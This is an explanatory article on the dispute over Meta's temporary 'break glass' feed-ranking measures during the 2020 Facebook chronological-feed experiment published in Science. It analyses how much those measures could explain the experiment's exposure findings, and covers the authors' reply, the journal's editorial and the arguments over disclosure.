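# The dispute over Meta's emergency feed changes during the 2020 Facebook election experiment

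## The experiment and the emergency measures that overlapped it

In July 2023 the journal *Science* published an experiment on whether Facebook's feed algorithm shaped political attitudes during the 2020 US presidential election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) found that showing people a feed in time order changed much of what they saw but had no effect on their attitudes that surveys could detect. Fourteen months later, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) objected that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had temporarily altered its usual feed during the experiment and that the 2023 paper did not report the change.

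The feed is the scrolling list of posts a user sees on Facebook. In a ranked feed, which is the default, an algorithm scores the available posts for each user and puts the highest scorers on top. A chronological feed shows the newest posts first. After the 2016 election, many people suspected that ranking fueled misinformation and partisan hostility, and a return to chronological order, the change tested in the experiment, became a popular proposal. Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee turned whistleblower, endorsed it, and it seemed to appeal to several members of Congress.

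### Who ran it

The experiment was part of a larger project, the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study. Meta's researchers proposed the project in early 2020 to Social Science One, which arranges academic access to company data. Two of its committee chairs, Talia Jomini Stroud, who teaches communication at UT Austin, and Joshua Tucker, a political scientist at NYU, assembled an academic team of seventeen that included themselves. Meta had no say in the choice. It paid for the research, which cost twenty million dollars according to CJR's *Meta let researchers study whether it stokes polarization. The results were polarizing* (2023), but did not pay the academics for taking part. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the project, explains that each paper had a few academic "core authors" with the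 final say over its analysis plan and text. Meta could ask for changes only to protect private information or meet legal duties. Meta's staff built the data tables and carried out much of the initial analysis, while the academics reviewed the code. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth, was a co-author of the feed paper, which Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan led. Nyhan also led a sister experiment, and declared direct research funding from Meta and attendance at a Meta event where the company covered food, travel or lodging. The project also appointed an outside observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), Wagner concluded that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers", but that the studies were rigorous and carefully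 checked.

### How the feed experiment worked

Recruitment began in August 2020, with survey invitations at the top of people's Facebook and Instagram feeds. Participants were adults living in the United States who gave informed consent, agreed to share their platform activity and could withdraw at any time. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) gives sample sizes of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users.

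The researchers then divided the participants at random. The control group kept the ranked feed and the treatment group got the chronological one. This arrangement lasted 91 days, from 24 September to 23 December 2020. It covered the last six weeks of the campaign, the vote on 3 November, and seven weeks of argument over the result.

The feed experiment collected data from platform records and five surveys. The records showed how long people spent on Facebook, which posts appeared in their feeds and how they interacted with those posts. The surveys covered attitudes, knowledge and political participation, including whether people voted. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that ran over the same 91 days and probably had the same survey calendar. In that experiment, two waves came before the treatment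 started, a third came in October, and two came after the vote, on 4–18 November and 9–23 December. All of its attitude outcomes came from the last two waves.

Guess and colleagues expected the chronological feed to reduce issue polarization (distance between the parties' supporters on policy), affective polarization (how much each side dislikes the other), political participation and knowledge of the campaign. For the main estimates, they weighted the sample by characteristics such as predicted ideology, number of friends and days active on the platform, so that the results would describe Facebook's users more generally and not just the volunteers, who were unusually heavy users.

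### What changed and what did not

The chronological feed substantially reduced Facebook use. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) reports that people with the ranked feed spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average monthly user in the US, while people with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological group therefore spent about a fifth less time on Facebook than the ranked group, and also liked, commented and reshared less.

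The chronological feed also changed what participants saw. Political content, which made up 13.5% of the average participant's feed, rose by 15.2%. Posts that a classifier marked as uncivil, about 3.2% of the feed, fell by 43%. According to Iyer's summary, the share from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from the opposing side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%; posts from friends and sources in the middle made up the difference.

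The dispute centres on the share of posts from untrustworthy sources, defined in this experiment as sources with two or more posts that fact-checkers had rated false. These posts made up 2.6% of Facebook feeds on average, and the chronological feed raised that share by 68.8%. Bagchi and colleagues report the same difference as a share 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one (1 divided by 1.688 is about 0.59). The difference is large in relative terms but small in absolute terms, an increase from 2.6% to roughly 4.4% of what people saw.

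The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in issue polarization, affective polarization, political knowledge or turnout. This does not prove that the effect was zero.

### Two kinds of validity

An experiment has internal validity if it correctly estimates the effect of its treatment in the setting where it ran. Here, that means the switch of feeds alone caused the gap between the two groups during those 91 days. Random assignment is a strong reason to think it did. Both groups lived through the same campaign and news, and a shock that affects both equally cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's results from the other's.

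External validity is whether the estimate also holds for other users, in another country, or against a ranked feed with different settings. External validity over time is usually called temporal validity.

Changing the ranking algorithm in the middle of the experiment complicates it because the change does not affect both groups equally. Demoting a post lowers its place in an order based on scores, which a chronological feed doesn't use, so a new demotion should mostly affect the control group. The experiment is still a fair comparison between the chronological feed and the ranked feed as Meta operated it that autumn. But the ranked feed was then an average over several versions of the algorithm, some of which existed for only a few weeks. Bagchi and colleagues write that the change affects the study's "validity and conclusion", and they go on to specify temporal validity. That label seems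 right, since the change left the randomization intact.

How much this matters depends on which measures Meta switched on, and when.

### The break-glass measures

Facebook had prepared a set of temporary emergency changes for the election, to slow the spread of harmful or false content if things went badly. Staff called them "break glass" measures, a reference to fire alarms. Nick Clegg, then the company's head of global affairs, spoke about them to two newspapers on 22 September 2020, two days before the experiment began. According to The Washington Times (2020), Clegg said the measures would "effectively throw a blanket" over content that might otherwise circulate freely, and that Facebook would use them only in an extremely chaotic or violent situation.

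Clegg did not say what the options were, and the public still lacks a full list with dates. The best substitute is a timeline in a paper that González-Bailón and colleagues, including Guess and Nyhan, published in December 2024, three months after the criticism. After Meta declined to give them more detail, they pieced the timeline together from a leaked memo of the House committee on the 6 January attack, reporting by BuzzFeed, and Jeff Horwitz's book *Broken Code*.

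The first measure on the timeline dates from 4 October, about a month before the election, when Facebook stopped recommending newly created groups. About one more followed every few days until the end of the month. Some were phased in. The "proportional demotion" of hate speech, for example, started at 25% strength on 20 October and reached full strength eight days later. A classifier estimated the probability that a post broke the rules, and the post's ranking was cut in proportion, so a post with a 10% chance of being hate speech had its ranking cut by 10%.

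Facebook introduced a second set of emergency measures after election day. On 4 November, supporters of Donald Trump opened a Facebook group called Stop the Steal, which gathered more than 360,000 members before the company removed it on 5 November. That day, Facebook also began demoting posts that matched keywords for voter-fraud claims, and posts by users who had repeatedly shared content that fact-checkers rated false. Two days later, it added a demotion for low-quality news publishers.

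By early December, Facebook's internal metrics for violence and incitement had returned to their pre-election levels, and between 30 November and 10 December the company withdrew many of the emergency measures. It reinstated some of them after a crowd of Trump supporters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The table lists the measures that have a usable starting date in the timeline.

| Acted on | Measure | Start (2020) | Withdrawn (2020) | Second run (2021) |
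|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed ranking | Slow links to unfamiliar web domains | 9 Oct | 10 Dec | None listed |
| Feed ranking | Demote political videos from low-quality news pages | 12 Oct | Kept | – |
| Feed ranking | Demote probable hate speech and graphic violence in proportion to the probability (incitement from 26 Oct) | 20 Oct | 3 Dec | 6 Jan to late Jan |
| Feed ranking | Stop boosting posts from groups that Facebook would not recommend | 20 Oct | 7 Dec | 6 Jan to 5 Apr |
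| Feed ranking | Demote posts predicted to be hate speech | 5 Nov | Kept, in modified form | – |
| Feed ranking | Demote posts with voter-fraud keywords | 5 Nov | 30 Nov | 6 Jan to 30 Jan |
| Feed ranking | Demote users who repeatedly posted misinformation | 5 Nov | 3 Dec | 14 Jan to 29 Jan |
| Feed ranking | Demote low-quality and boost high-quality news publishers | 7 Nov | 10 Dec | 13 Jan to 16 Feb |
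| Recommendations | Leave out groups less than 21 days old | 4 Oct | Kept | – |
| Recommendations | Leave out political groups | 20 Oct | Kept | – |
| Recommendations | Leave out low-quality news pages | 22 Oct | 10 Dec | 6 Jan to 16 Feb |
| Invitations | Limit each user to 100 invitations to a group | 15 Oct | December, exact date unclear | None listed |
| Comments | Freeze comments in groups with much hate speech or incitement | 21 Oct | 1 Dec | 6 Jan to 29 Jan |
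| Groups | Require administrators to approve posts in groups with a record of violations | 5 Nov | Not listed | – |

Bagchi and colleagues are too broad in describing all the measures, 63 by their count, as changes to the news feed. Of the fourteen in the table, eight changed how the feed ranked posts. The other six limited which groups and pages Facebook suggested, how fast groups could grow, and what people could post or comment inside them. The timeline also mentions a block on renaming groups with terms that cast doubt on the election, which was not a ranking change either. Measures that didn't change ranking could still affect what circulated on Facebook, but presumably for both groups in the experiment, since users with a chronological feed could just as easily belong to a restricted Facebook group. Nobody outside Meta can say how many of the remaining measures, more than forty, were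 ranking changes.

Sources differ slightly on the total number of measures. The committee memo lists 63 and Horwitz's book lists 64. They differ more on how many were withdrawn. The memo gives at least 34, while an internal spreadsheet that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) described gives as many as 22, though the two may have counted different things. In *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*, Guy Rosen, Meta's vice president of integrity, played down the temporary measures as a small part of a much longer effort. He also pointed to the removal of more than 890 militarized movements (Rosen, 2021).

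Not every change that autumn made the platform stricter. In early November, a system that deleted or restricted high-profile posts for breaking the rules stopped working. By the time engineers understood the fault in mid-January, it had let through 3,100 highly viral posts. The ordinary ranked feed already demoted posts that fact-checkers had rated false, so the emergency demotions added to an existing penalty.

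The last feed-ranking entry in the table matters most for the finding about untrustworthy sources. Facebook gave news publishers an internal rating, the News Ecosystem Quality (NEQ) score. The emergency change moved publishers with low scores down the feed and those with high scores up. Mark Zuckerberg had held it back in October because he was concerned about altering which news people saw just before an election. Facebook activated it on 7 November, the day news organizations called the race for Joe Biden. It reduced the change to 75% strength on 1 December, 50% on 3 December and 25% on 8 December, then turned it off on 10 December.

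The NEQ change was therefore in force for about 33 of the experiment's 91 days, and at full strength for only 24. It was not in force for the first six weeks. Facebook also demoted users who repeatedly posted misinformation, a criterion that resembles the experiment's definition of an untrustworthy source, for a similar but slightly shorter period. Facebook restored the NEQ change on 13 January, weeks after the experiment had ended, and withdrew it again on 16 February. This second period falls within the longer one, 3 November to 8 March, in which Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources dropped by about 24%.

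## How much of the exposure result the measures could explain

Untrustworthy sources made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological feed. Bagchi and colleagues used separate data to judge how much the emergency measures had widened that gap. The data came from the Facebook URLs dataset, which Meta compiled for outside researchers and which gives aggregate counts of the users who viewed, clicked and shared each link.

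### Where the 24% comes from

Bagchi and colleagues took links to more than a thousand news sources and classified the sources using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets. They counted a source as untrustworthy if its grade for factual reporting was mixed, low or very low. For each week from mid-2020 to mid-2021, they calculated the fraction of all news views that went to untrustworthy sources. This fraction was about 24% lower between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021 than in other weeks. The fall is relative, so a share of 10% would have become 7.6%. Scores from NewsGuard, a company that also rates news sites, gave similar results, so the finding doesn't depend on one rater's judgment.

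Bagchi and colleagues conclude that a "considerable portion" of the 40.9% gap "may be attributable" to the temporary changes. In the abstract of the published version, they go further and write that they "demonstrate" a systematic reduction of misinformation in the experiment's control group. The data can't show this because they describe Facebook users in general and contain no separate figures for the control group.

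Bagchi and colleagues qualify the cautious version by noting that researchers can measure untrustworthy content in different ways, and that their window only partly overlaps with the experiment. They add that election misinformation may have surged in the same months. If it did, the surge hid part of the measures' effect, which was then larger than 24%.

The dataset is another complication because Facebook, to protect privacy, left out any link that fewer than about 100 users had shared publicly. *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* (Allen, Mobius and colleagues, 2021) compared an earlier release of the dataset with the browsing records of a panel of desktop users. In December 2018, fake news received 10% of the clicks in the dataset but only 2.5% in the panel. The paper traced most of the difference to the threshold. The dataset contained 84% of the fake-news links that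 panel members had clicked but only half of the credible-news links, because people share fake news publicly more often.

An exaggeration of this kind would not change the percentage fall if it stayed constant, but it may not have, because several emergency measures aimed to slow sharing. If an untrustworthy link that would normally have collected 150 public shares collected only 80, it would drop out of the dataset along with its remaining views, and the fall would look steeper than it was.

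### What a 24% cut would do to the gap

Bagchi and colleagues do not estimate the gap that would have remained without the measures. The rough calculation below is an illustration and comes from neither team.

Set the untrustworthy share of the chronological feed at 100. The ranked feed's share, averaged over the 91 days, was then 59.1. Suppose the emergency measures cut the ranked feed's normal share by a proportion c, and did so for a fraction f of the experiment. The average came out at the normal share times (1 − fc), so the normal share must have been 59.1/(1 − fc). With c at 0.24, the answer depends on how long the cut lasted:

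| Period of the cut | Days out of 91 | Ranked feed's share without the cut | Remaining gap | Part of the 40.9% gap explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the NEQ change was on (7 Nov to 9 Dec) | 33 | 64.7 | 35% | 14% |
| From election day to the end (3 Nov to 23 Dec) | 51 | 68.3 | 32% | 22% |
| From the first known ranking measure until most had ended (9 Oct to 9 Dec) | 62 | 70.7 | 29% | 28% |
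| The whole experiment | 91 | 77.8 | 22% | 46% |

In the row that uses Bagchi and colleagues' own dates, the measures explain between a fifth and a quarter of the gap. Without the measures, untrustworthy sources would have made up about 3.0% of the ordinary ranked feed instead of 2.6%, and the chronological feed would still have raised that share by about 46%, compared with the 68.8% the experiment reported. "Considerable" is a fair description of the last row, but that row is calculated as if the measures had been running since 24 September, which they had not.

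Erasing the gap would take a cut of about 73%, sustained over all 51 days. The NEQ change could not have done this alone, because even if it had removed every post from untrustworthy sources for the 33 days it was in effect, a gap of about 7% would have remained.

Two other experiments from the same election give a sense of how large a 73% cut is. Removing reshared posts from participants' feeds lowered the amount of untrustworthy content by 30.6%, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released*. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, report that directly reducing content from untrustworthy sources lowered exposure by about 70%. To produce a 73% cut, the emergency measures would have had to reduce exposure more than an intervention designed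 to do so.

There is also reason to expect a gap in normal times. González-Bailón and colleagues describe a standing policy under which Facebook reduced the visibility of any page with two "strikes" from fact-checkers in 90 days, and of any group with three. The experiment defined an untrustworthy source in a similar way. Facebook probably applied the penalty through ranking. If so, switching someone to a chronological feed removed it, even when no emergency measures were in place.

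The calculation rests on assumptions that may be wrong, including that every day should count equally. If participants looked at more posts in the tense weeks after the vote than in September, those weeks should count for more, and the measures would explain more of the gap. The measures would explain less if participants' use of Facebook declined over the three months.

A weaker assumption is that the 24% figure also applies to the experiment's measure of exposure. The experiment used fact-checkers' ratings of individual posts to identify untrustworthy content, and measured it as a share of everything in the feed, including family photos. Bagchi and colleagues used each news site's overall rating and measured untrustworthy content as a share of news views only.

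The choice of denominator matters because the NEQ change boosted good publishers as well as demoting bad ones. Suppose that untrustworthy sites get 10 of every 100 news views, and that views of trustworthy sites then rise from 90 to 122. The untrustworthy share of news falls by 24%, even though views of untrustworthy sites haven't changed. The experiment's measure would barely change, because news is a small part of the feed. The boost to good publishers can't fully explain the 24% fall, because Bagchi and colleagues also found that articles from low-quality sources got fewer views on average. But the example suggests that 24% is a high estimate for the experiment's measure.

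There are also reasons to think the measures explain more of the result. Bagchi and colleagues' comparison weeks include most of October, when Facebook had already switched on several ranking measures. If those had begun to work, the baseline was already lowered and the 24% understates the full effect. The NEQ change may also have reduced the kind of content at issue more than other content. According to the House committee memo, which González-Bailón and colleagues quote in their timeline, publishers with low NEQ scores accounted for as much as seventy percent of pages' posts delegitimizing the election.

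Because exposure varied so much between users, the measures could explain more or less of the exposure result than total views suggest. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues, using data on all active US adults, found that the average user saw little from untrustworthy sources and that a small minority saw a great deal. Bagchi and colleagues measured total views, which mostly reflect that minority. An average across participants' feeds gives more weight to light viewers, and the measures may have affected light and heavy viewers differently.

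Finally, the calculation assumes the measures did not affect the chronological feed, which is probably too simple. Almost everyone on Facebook had the ranked feed. If they saw fewer untrustworthy posts, they had fewer to reshare, so fewer reached their friends in the chronological group. If the chronological share also fell over the 51 days, by half as much as the ranked share, the gap without the measures would have been about 36%, not 32%. The larger this effect on the chronological feed, the more the calculation overstates how much of the difference between the feeds the measures explain.

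### Whether the measures caused the fall

So far the calculation has granted that the emergency measures produced the whole 24%. The dates give some reason to doubt it.

If the NEQ change drove the fall, the untrustworthy share should have dropped when Facebook switched it on, recovered between its two runs, and dropped again in January. Bagchi and colleagues' window begins four days before the NEQ change and ends three weeks after its final withdrawal, and the change was in force on only 67 of the window's 126 days. The four days at the start hardly matter in weekly data, but the five-week interruption should be visible. Bagchi and colleagues give one average for the whole window instead of comparing the weeks with and without the change, which would have been a much stronger test.

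The NEQ explanation might still hold if the effect was stronger but occurred on fewer days. An average fall of 24% over 126 days could consist of a 45% cut on 67 days and no cut on the rest. With a 45% cut lasting 33 days, the formula gives a gap of about 29%, so most of the experiment's result remains.

More than half of the window, 75 days, also falls after the experiment ended. That period includes the attack on the Capitol. Facebook barred Trump on 7 January 2021, and on 11 January it began removing posts containing the phrase "Stop the Steal". Either step could have lowered the average without affecting the feeds that participants saw before Christmas.

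The news also changed during this period. People turn to established outlets for results when a presidential race is undecided, which lowers the share of news from untrustworthy sources even without a change to the algorithm. The same weeks produced a wave of false fraud claims, which raises that share. A before-and-after comparison measures only the net change, so it can't show how much of it Facebook caused.

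An earlier study of the same change illustrates the difficulty, because later papers describe its results differently. Bandy and Diakopoulos (2023), in *Facebook's news feed algorithm and the 2020 US election*, used web-browsing data to test whether Facebook sent people to different publishers after the election. González-Bailón and colleagues cite the study as suggesting "minimal effects", while *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) credits the changes with lowering visits to low-quality sources.

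These summaries are compatible because, as Bagchi and colleagues report, Bandy and Diakopoulos found that traffic from Facebook to both high-quality and low-quality news sources fell after the election. That is not what one would expect from a change designed to shift attention from low-quality sources to high-quality ones, and waning interest in the news would produce much the same pattern. Bandy and Diakopoulos also found no substantial change in views of five prominent outlets, though the NEQ change should have increased those views if the outlets had high NEQ scores.

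Bagchi and colleagues regard their results as consistent with the traffic data. They measured average views per news item across more than a thousand sources, whereas the traffic data cover total visits to five outlets. The two results therefore don't directly contradict each other, because people can see fewer links from a site without a matching change in clicks, and a change among hundreds of small publishers would not show up in five large ones. But the traffic data don't independently support the 24% figure.

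A quick analysis from the time, written for the watchdog group Media Matters (Gogarty, 2020), found that right-leaning pages kept their usual level of engagement in the 20 days after the election, despite the reported change to the algorithm. This also suggests that the measures did not have a large effect, but it is less relevant because it counted likes, comments and shares rather than views, and looked at pages' political lean rather than their reliability.

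### A billion reshared posts

The best evidence that Facebook's interventions reduced misinformation comes from the experimenters' side. González-Bailón and colleagues followed about 1 billion posts that US adults reshared at least once between 1 July 2020 and 1 February 2021. They had detailed data on the 12.1 million posts with 100 or more reshares, which drew a little over half of all views. Fact-checkers had rated about 114,000 of these posts false.

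Views of the false posts fell from around 50 million a day in early July to almost none just before the election. They spiked the day after the vote, fell to very low levels again in the second half of November, and rose once Facebook began withdrawing the measures. The number of widely shared false posts rose about tenfold in early to mid December, when one would not expect a surge in political misinformation.

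González-Bailón and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that Facebook moderated content more and more heavily as the election approached, and that the emergency measures sped this up. They argue that interest in politics should grow before a vote, along with the supply of misinformation, so a steep decline needs an explanation other than fading interest.

The emergency measures fit only part of the exposure curve. The decline began in July, three months before the first measure on the public timeline, and González-Bailón and colleagues suspect that Facebook made important changes that nobody has documented. Exposure also spiked after election day, while October's measures were still in force. González-Bailón and colleagues suggest that the measures were poorly suited to the new falsehoods, or that enforcement could not keep up with the volume.

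The curve is also hard to reconcile with Bagchi and colleagues' account. It shows misinformation almost disappearing before 3 November and then jumping, while in their data the untrustworthy share starts to fall on 3 November. The likely reason is that the two datasets track different material. Individual users started 89% of the widely shared false posts, and most posts by users contain no link, so those posts would never enter the URLs dataset that Bagchi and colleagues used. Most of the false posts would not count as untrustworthy in the experiment either, if it applied the label as González-Bailón and colleagues do, to pages, groups and web domains but not to users.

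In their supplement, González-Bailón and colleagues therefore provide a more relevant series, which covers widely shared posts that came from, or linked to, untrustworthy sources in this sense. These made up 7.8% of widely shared posts, compared with 0.9% for posts that were themselves rated false. Their number also declined before the election, but less sharply. It recovered towards the end of November, while the NEQ change was still on, and did not drop after 6 January, when Facebook brought several measures back. The series closest to what the experiment measured therefore shows weaker signs of an effect from the emergency measures. Because it counts posts rather than measuring their share of users' feeds, it can't be used to correct the 24% figure.

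Neither study can isolate the measures' effect, and more data of the same kind would not help much. Both follow the whole platform over time, with no comparison group of users whose feed stayed on the old settings. Facebook also introduced many measures at once and in response to events, so their effects are hard to separate from each other and from the surges they were meant to contain. Even a proven drop across the platform would not show that the measures affected the exposure result, because the drop could come from measures that did not change ranking and so did not affect the gap between the feeds.

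Comparing the gap in exposure between the experiment's two groups day by day would largely cancel out changes in the supply of news. According to the public timeline, none of the emergency ranking measures had begun in the first fifteen days, from 24 September to 8 October. If the gap was already near 40% in those days, the measures did not create it. If it widened sharply on 7 November and shrank again after 10 December, they probably account for a good part of it.

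## The authors' reply, the journal's response and the argument over disclosure

Guess and colleagues did not dispute that Facebook had altered the ranked feed during their experiment. *Science* published their reply and the criticism by Bagchi and colleagues on 26 September 2024 as eLetters, which are comments the journal posts online with an article.

### What the reply concedes

Guess and colleagues wrote that they had compared the chronological feed with the ranking system Facebook was running "at the time". Courthouse News quotes their reply in *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* and reports that the team also agreed readers should not extend the findings to algorithms from other periods. Graham (2024) reports in *Is big tech harming society?* that they accepted the results "might have been different" if Facebook had changed its algorithm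 in another way. They maintained that the paper's conclusions stand. They therefore treat the emergency measures as a limit on how far the result generalizes rather than a flaw in the experiment.

On the narrow point they are right, since the random assignment kept the comparison fair.

But "at the time" identifies the control condition only by its dates. Suppose a hospital compares a new drug with standard care, and halfway through the trial its doctors raise a dose in the standard treatment. The comparison is still fair, but a doctor elsewhere can't make much use of the result without knowing which dose the control patients got. Readers of the 2023 paper had even less information, because nothing in the paper indicated that the algorithm had changed. Many would have assumed that the control group had the feed Facebook shows in an ordinary month.

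The authors also point out that the original paper included a caveat about the algorithm. In the passage that Bagchi and colleagues quote, it says that results might differ if another ranking system were "used as an alternative to the status quo feed-ranking algorithms". Read literally, this caveat is about the treatment, and means that the outcome may change if the ranked feed is replaced with something other than a chronological one. It doesn't tell readers that the status quo was changing, and the phrase "status quo" would lead most people to think it wasn't.

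### Overstatement on both sides

In their letter, the critics are fairly careful about how much of the exposure gap they attribute to the temporary changes, but the publicity was less careful. University College Dublin's *New eLetter in Science questions Meta-funded study* (2024) announced the work of Przemysław Grabowicz, the letter's senior author, who had recently joined the university. The headline now has "questions", but the page's web address still contains "debunks".

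The release also says that the new algorithm cut views of misinformation by "at least 24%", whereas the letter says "around 24%" and is referring to a share of news views. The "at least" may come from the letter's remark about a possible surge in election misinformation, but not all of the letter's other caveats suggest a larger reduction. The release also says the experiment took place while Meta was using a new algorithm instead of its standard one, although the NEQ change covered only about a third of the experiment.

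Graham, who studies digital media at Queensland University of Technology, went further and wrote that the reported reduction in exposure was "likely due to the algorithmic changes". That claim is hard to defend, because the critics' own dates and 24% figure imply that the measures account for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the gap.

Grabowicz's better complaint was that the paper gives "the impression that the standard Facebook algorithm is good at stopping misinformation". The experiment measured only whether the ranked feed of that autumn contained a smaller share of posts from untrustworthy sources than a chronological feed, and a feed could meet that standard without being good at stopping misinformation.

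Meta overstated the findings too. Graham quotes Nick Clegg as saying the study showed "no detectable impact" of Meta's algorithms on how polarized people are or what they think about politics, but the study compared two feeds over three months and did not test Facebook's algorithms in general. After the eLetters appeared, Meta told *Science* that it stood by Clegg's statements. Its position is less cautious than that of the academics whose work it cites, who had just agreed that the result applies to the feed as it was at the time.

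### What the journal did

In addition to the two eLetters, *Science* ran an editorial, *Context matters in social media* (2024), by Holden Thorp, the journal's editor in chief, and Valda Vinson. The editorial opens by restating the main finding on attitudes, without withdrawing it.

Thorp explained the decision to The Wall Street Journal, and Slashdot excerpted the newspaper's report in *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Criticism of a published paper often appears below it online, and the editors wanted a more prominent caveat. Thorp said that no correction was warranted, but added, "There's an election coming up, and we care about people citing this paper." According to the newspaper's summary of the editorial, Meta's emergency efforts may have swayed the study's conclusions.

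An editorial seems a reasonable response to an omission, because Bagchi and colleagues had not found a wrong number in the paper or a mistake in its analysis. However, an editorial reaches only the readers who find it.

On 6 December 2024, *Science* published a correction to the paper by Guess and colleagues. The bibliographic record gives no reason for it. Thorp had said ten weeks earlier that the dispute did not call for a correction, so the timing alone is poor evidence that the correction is connected to the dispute.

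### What Meta told the researchers

Thorp also asked who had known about the measures. Meta replied that it had been forthcoming and, according to Graham, that it had made the changes clear to the researchers at the time. Courthouse News reports that Michael Wagner, the project's outside observer, gave Thorp a somewhat different account. He said that Facebook had stated publicly that it was changing its algorithm, but that the researchers did not discuss the subject widely. When Thorp asked whether the company should have been more open with them, Wagner answered that "it doesn't do Facebook any favors" when so many people are looking for things it has hidden.

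Meta refused to give the academics more details of the measures. In the supplement to their December 2024 paper, González-Bailón and colleagues report that the company cited "adversarial risks", meaning that people could use the details to get around the measures and make them less effective in future.

All of these accounts can be true if Meta told the researchers that it was taking emergency measures but not exactly which ones, when, or how strong they were. In that case, "forthcoming" overstates Meta's openness, because the researchers needed those details to interpret the control condition.

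Meta's reason has some merit. Facebook reused several measures within weeks of withdrawing them, and a list of the keywords that triggered a demotion would help people avoid it. Start and end dates would help them very little. Meta also seems to have applied its concern unevenly. It asked González-Bailón and colleagues to correct their draft's description of its standing penalties for repeat offenders by adding that groups needed three strikes, not two, before Facebook reduced their visibility. Knowing that threshold would help people avoid the penalty, yet Meta wanted it in the paper. It still would not describe the emergency measures, though they were four years old when the paper came out.

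Meta could also have briefed the academics in confidence, since the project's rules already let it request changes to a draft to protect confidential information.

None of this fully excuses the omission from the 2023 paper. The supplement does not date the request, so the academics may have made it before or after that paper appeared. Either way, they could have reported that the measures existed, since Clegg had spoken about them publicly and the press had reported on their withdrawal by 2021. Twelve of the paper's authors worked for Meta, according to University College Dublin. A short paragraph disclosing Facebook's temporary ranking changes, with whatever dates were public, would have prevented most of this dispute.

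### Could a company change its feed because it is under study?

The wider lesson Bagchi and colleagues draw from the omission is that preregistering an experiment doesn't stop the platform from changing during it. Guess and colleagues had preregistered theirs, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. This makes it harder for researchers to choose, after seeing the results, the analysis that gives the answer they like. But companies don't register changes to their algorithms, in advance or afterwards, so a company that knew it was being studied could "conceivably" alter its feed to look better.

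The project kept its registered plans under embargo during the research, and Meta already knew what was in them because its own staff had helped write them. The university's release argues that preregistration is part of the problem because it tells companies what researchers are looking for, which doesn't fit this case. The danger comes from Meta being both a partner in the research and the operator of the platform being studied.

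No public evidence suggests that Meta introduced the measures to influence the experiment, and Bagchi and colleagues do not say that it did. The timing suggests otherwise. A company trying to make its ranked feed look better would have wanted to demote low-quality publishers throughout the experiment, from 24 September to 23 December. Facebook introduced the demotion when the experiment was almost half over and started to weaken it with three weeks to go. According to the House committee memo in González-Bailón and colleagues' timeline, Facebook introduced the measures because incitement and false claims of voter fraud rose sharply after the vote. To explain why Facebook later withdrew them, Bagchi and colleagues cite employees who claimed, in internal documents and interviews, that the company put growth first.

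Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) are harsher in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. They call the measures secret and a deviation from the preregistered plan, and compare them to fitting factories with air filters only while someone is measuring the pollution.

The comparison is vivid, but "only while" unfairly implies that the measuring was the reason for the filters. Facebook timed its measures to the election and the riot at the Capitol, not to the experiment. "Secret" is partly right, since the company announced that it had emergency measures but didn't say what they were. Calling the measures a deviation stretches the term, because a preregistered plan commits researchers to an analysis without requiring a company to leave its product unchanged.

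Bak-Coleman and colleagues make a much stronger point when they say that reviewers and editors could not take the measures into account because the paper did not mention them. A reviewer who had known about them might well have asked for the exposure results before and after 7 November. This criticism does not depend on Meta's motives, because an unreported change misleads readers just as much when it is innocent.

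### The quarrel reaches PNAS

In 2025 an article in another journal, *PNAS*, extended the argument from one experiment to the whole project. In *Our changing information ecosystem for science and why it matters*, Krause, Freiling and Scheufele (2025) argued that social media platforms prevent researchers from producing reliable data, and that studies of echo chambers and filter bubbles show this. Their article is mostly about how scientists communicate with the public, but in passing they describe recent research as "granting industry partners control over the coding of variables", and say that platforms invest in research that contradicts earlier findings "in order to absolve their platforms of responsibility" for harm.

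Two of the 2020 project's academics, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), replied that November in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*. They agreed that corporations have too much power over access to data, and said they had long argued something similar, but they strongly disagreed with both descriptions of the research.

*Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* makes two main complaints. The first is that when academics rely on a platform's own classifiers and categories, others can't replicate their findings, and reviewers can't judge the work properly if the authors don't disclose that reliance. The second is that Meta intentionally used break-glass measures while the project was collecting data, and that "none of the original publications explicitly referenced these manipulations".

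González-Bailón and colleagues' supplement partly supports each side on the first complaint. The study did rely on Meta's classifiers to decide which posts counted as political, which counted as news and which users counted as liberal or conservative. But the researchers disclose this in the supplement and give error rates, some of them high. When the news classifier labeled a Spanish-language link as news, it was right only 42% of the time. The ideology classifier identified only 30% of the participants who described themselves as moderates in surveys. Outsiders can therefore judge how accurate the classifiers were, but they can't rerun the study with better ones.

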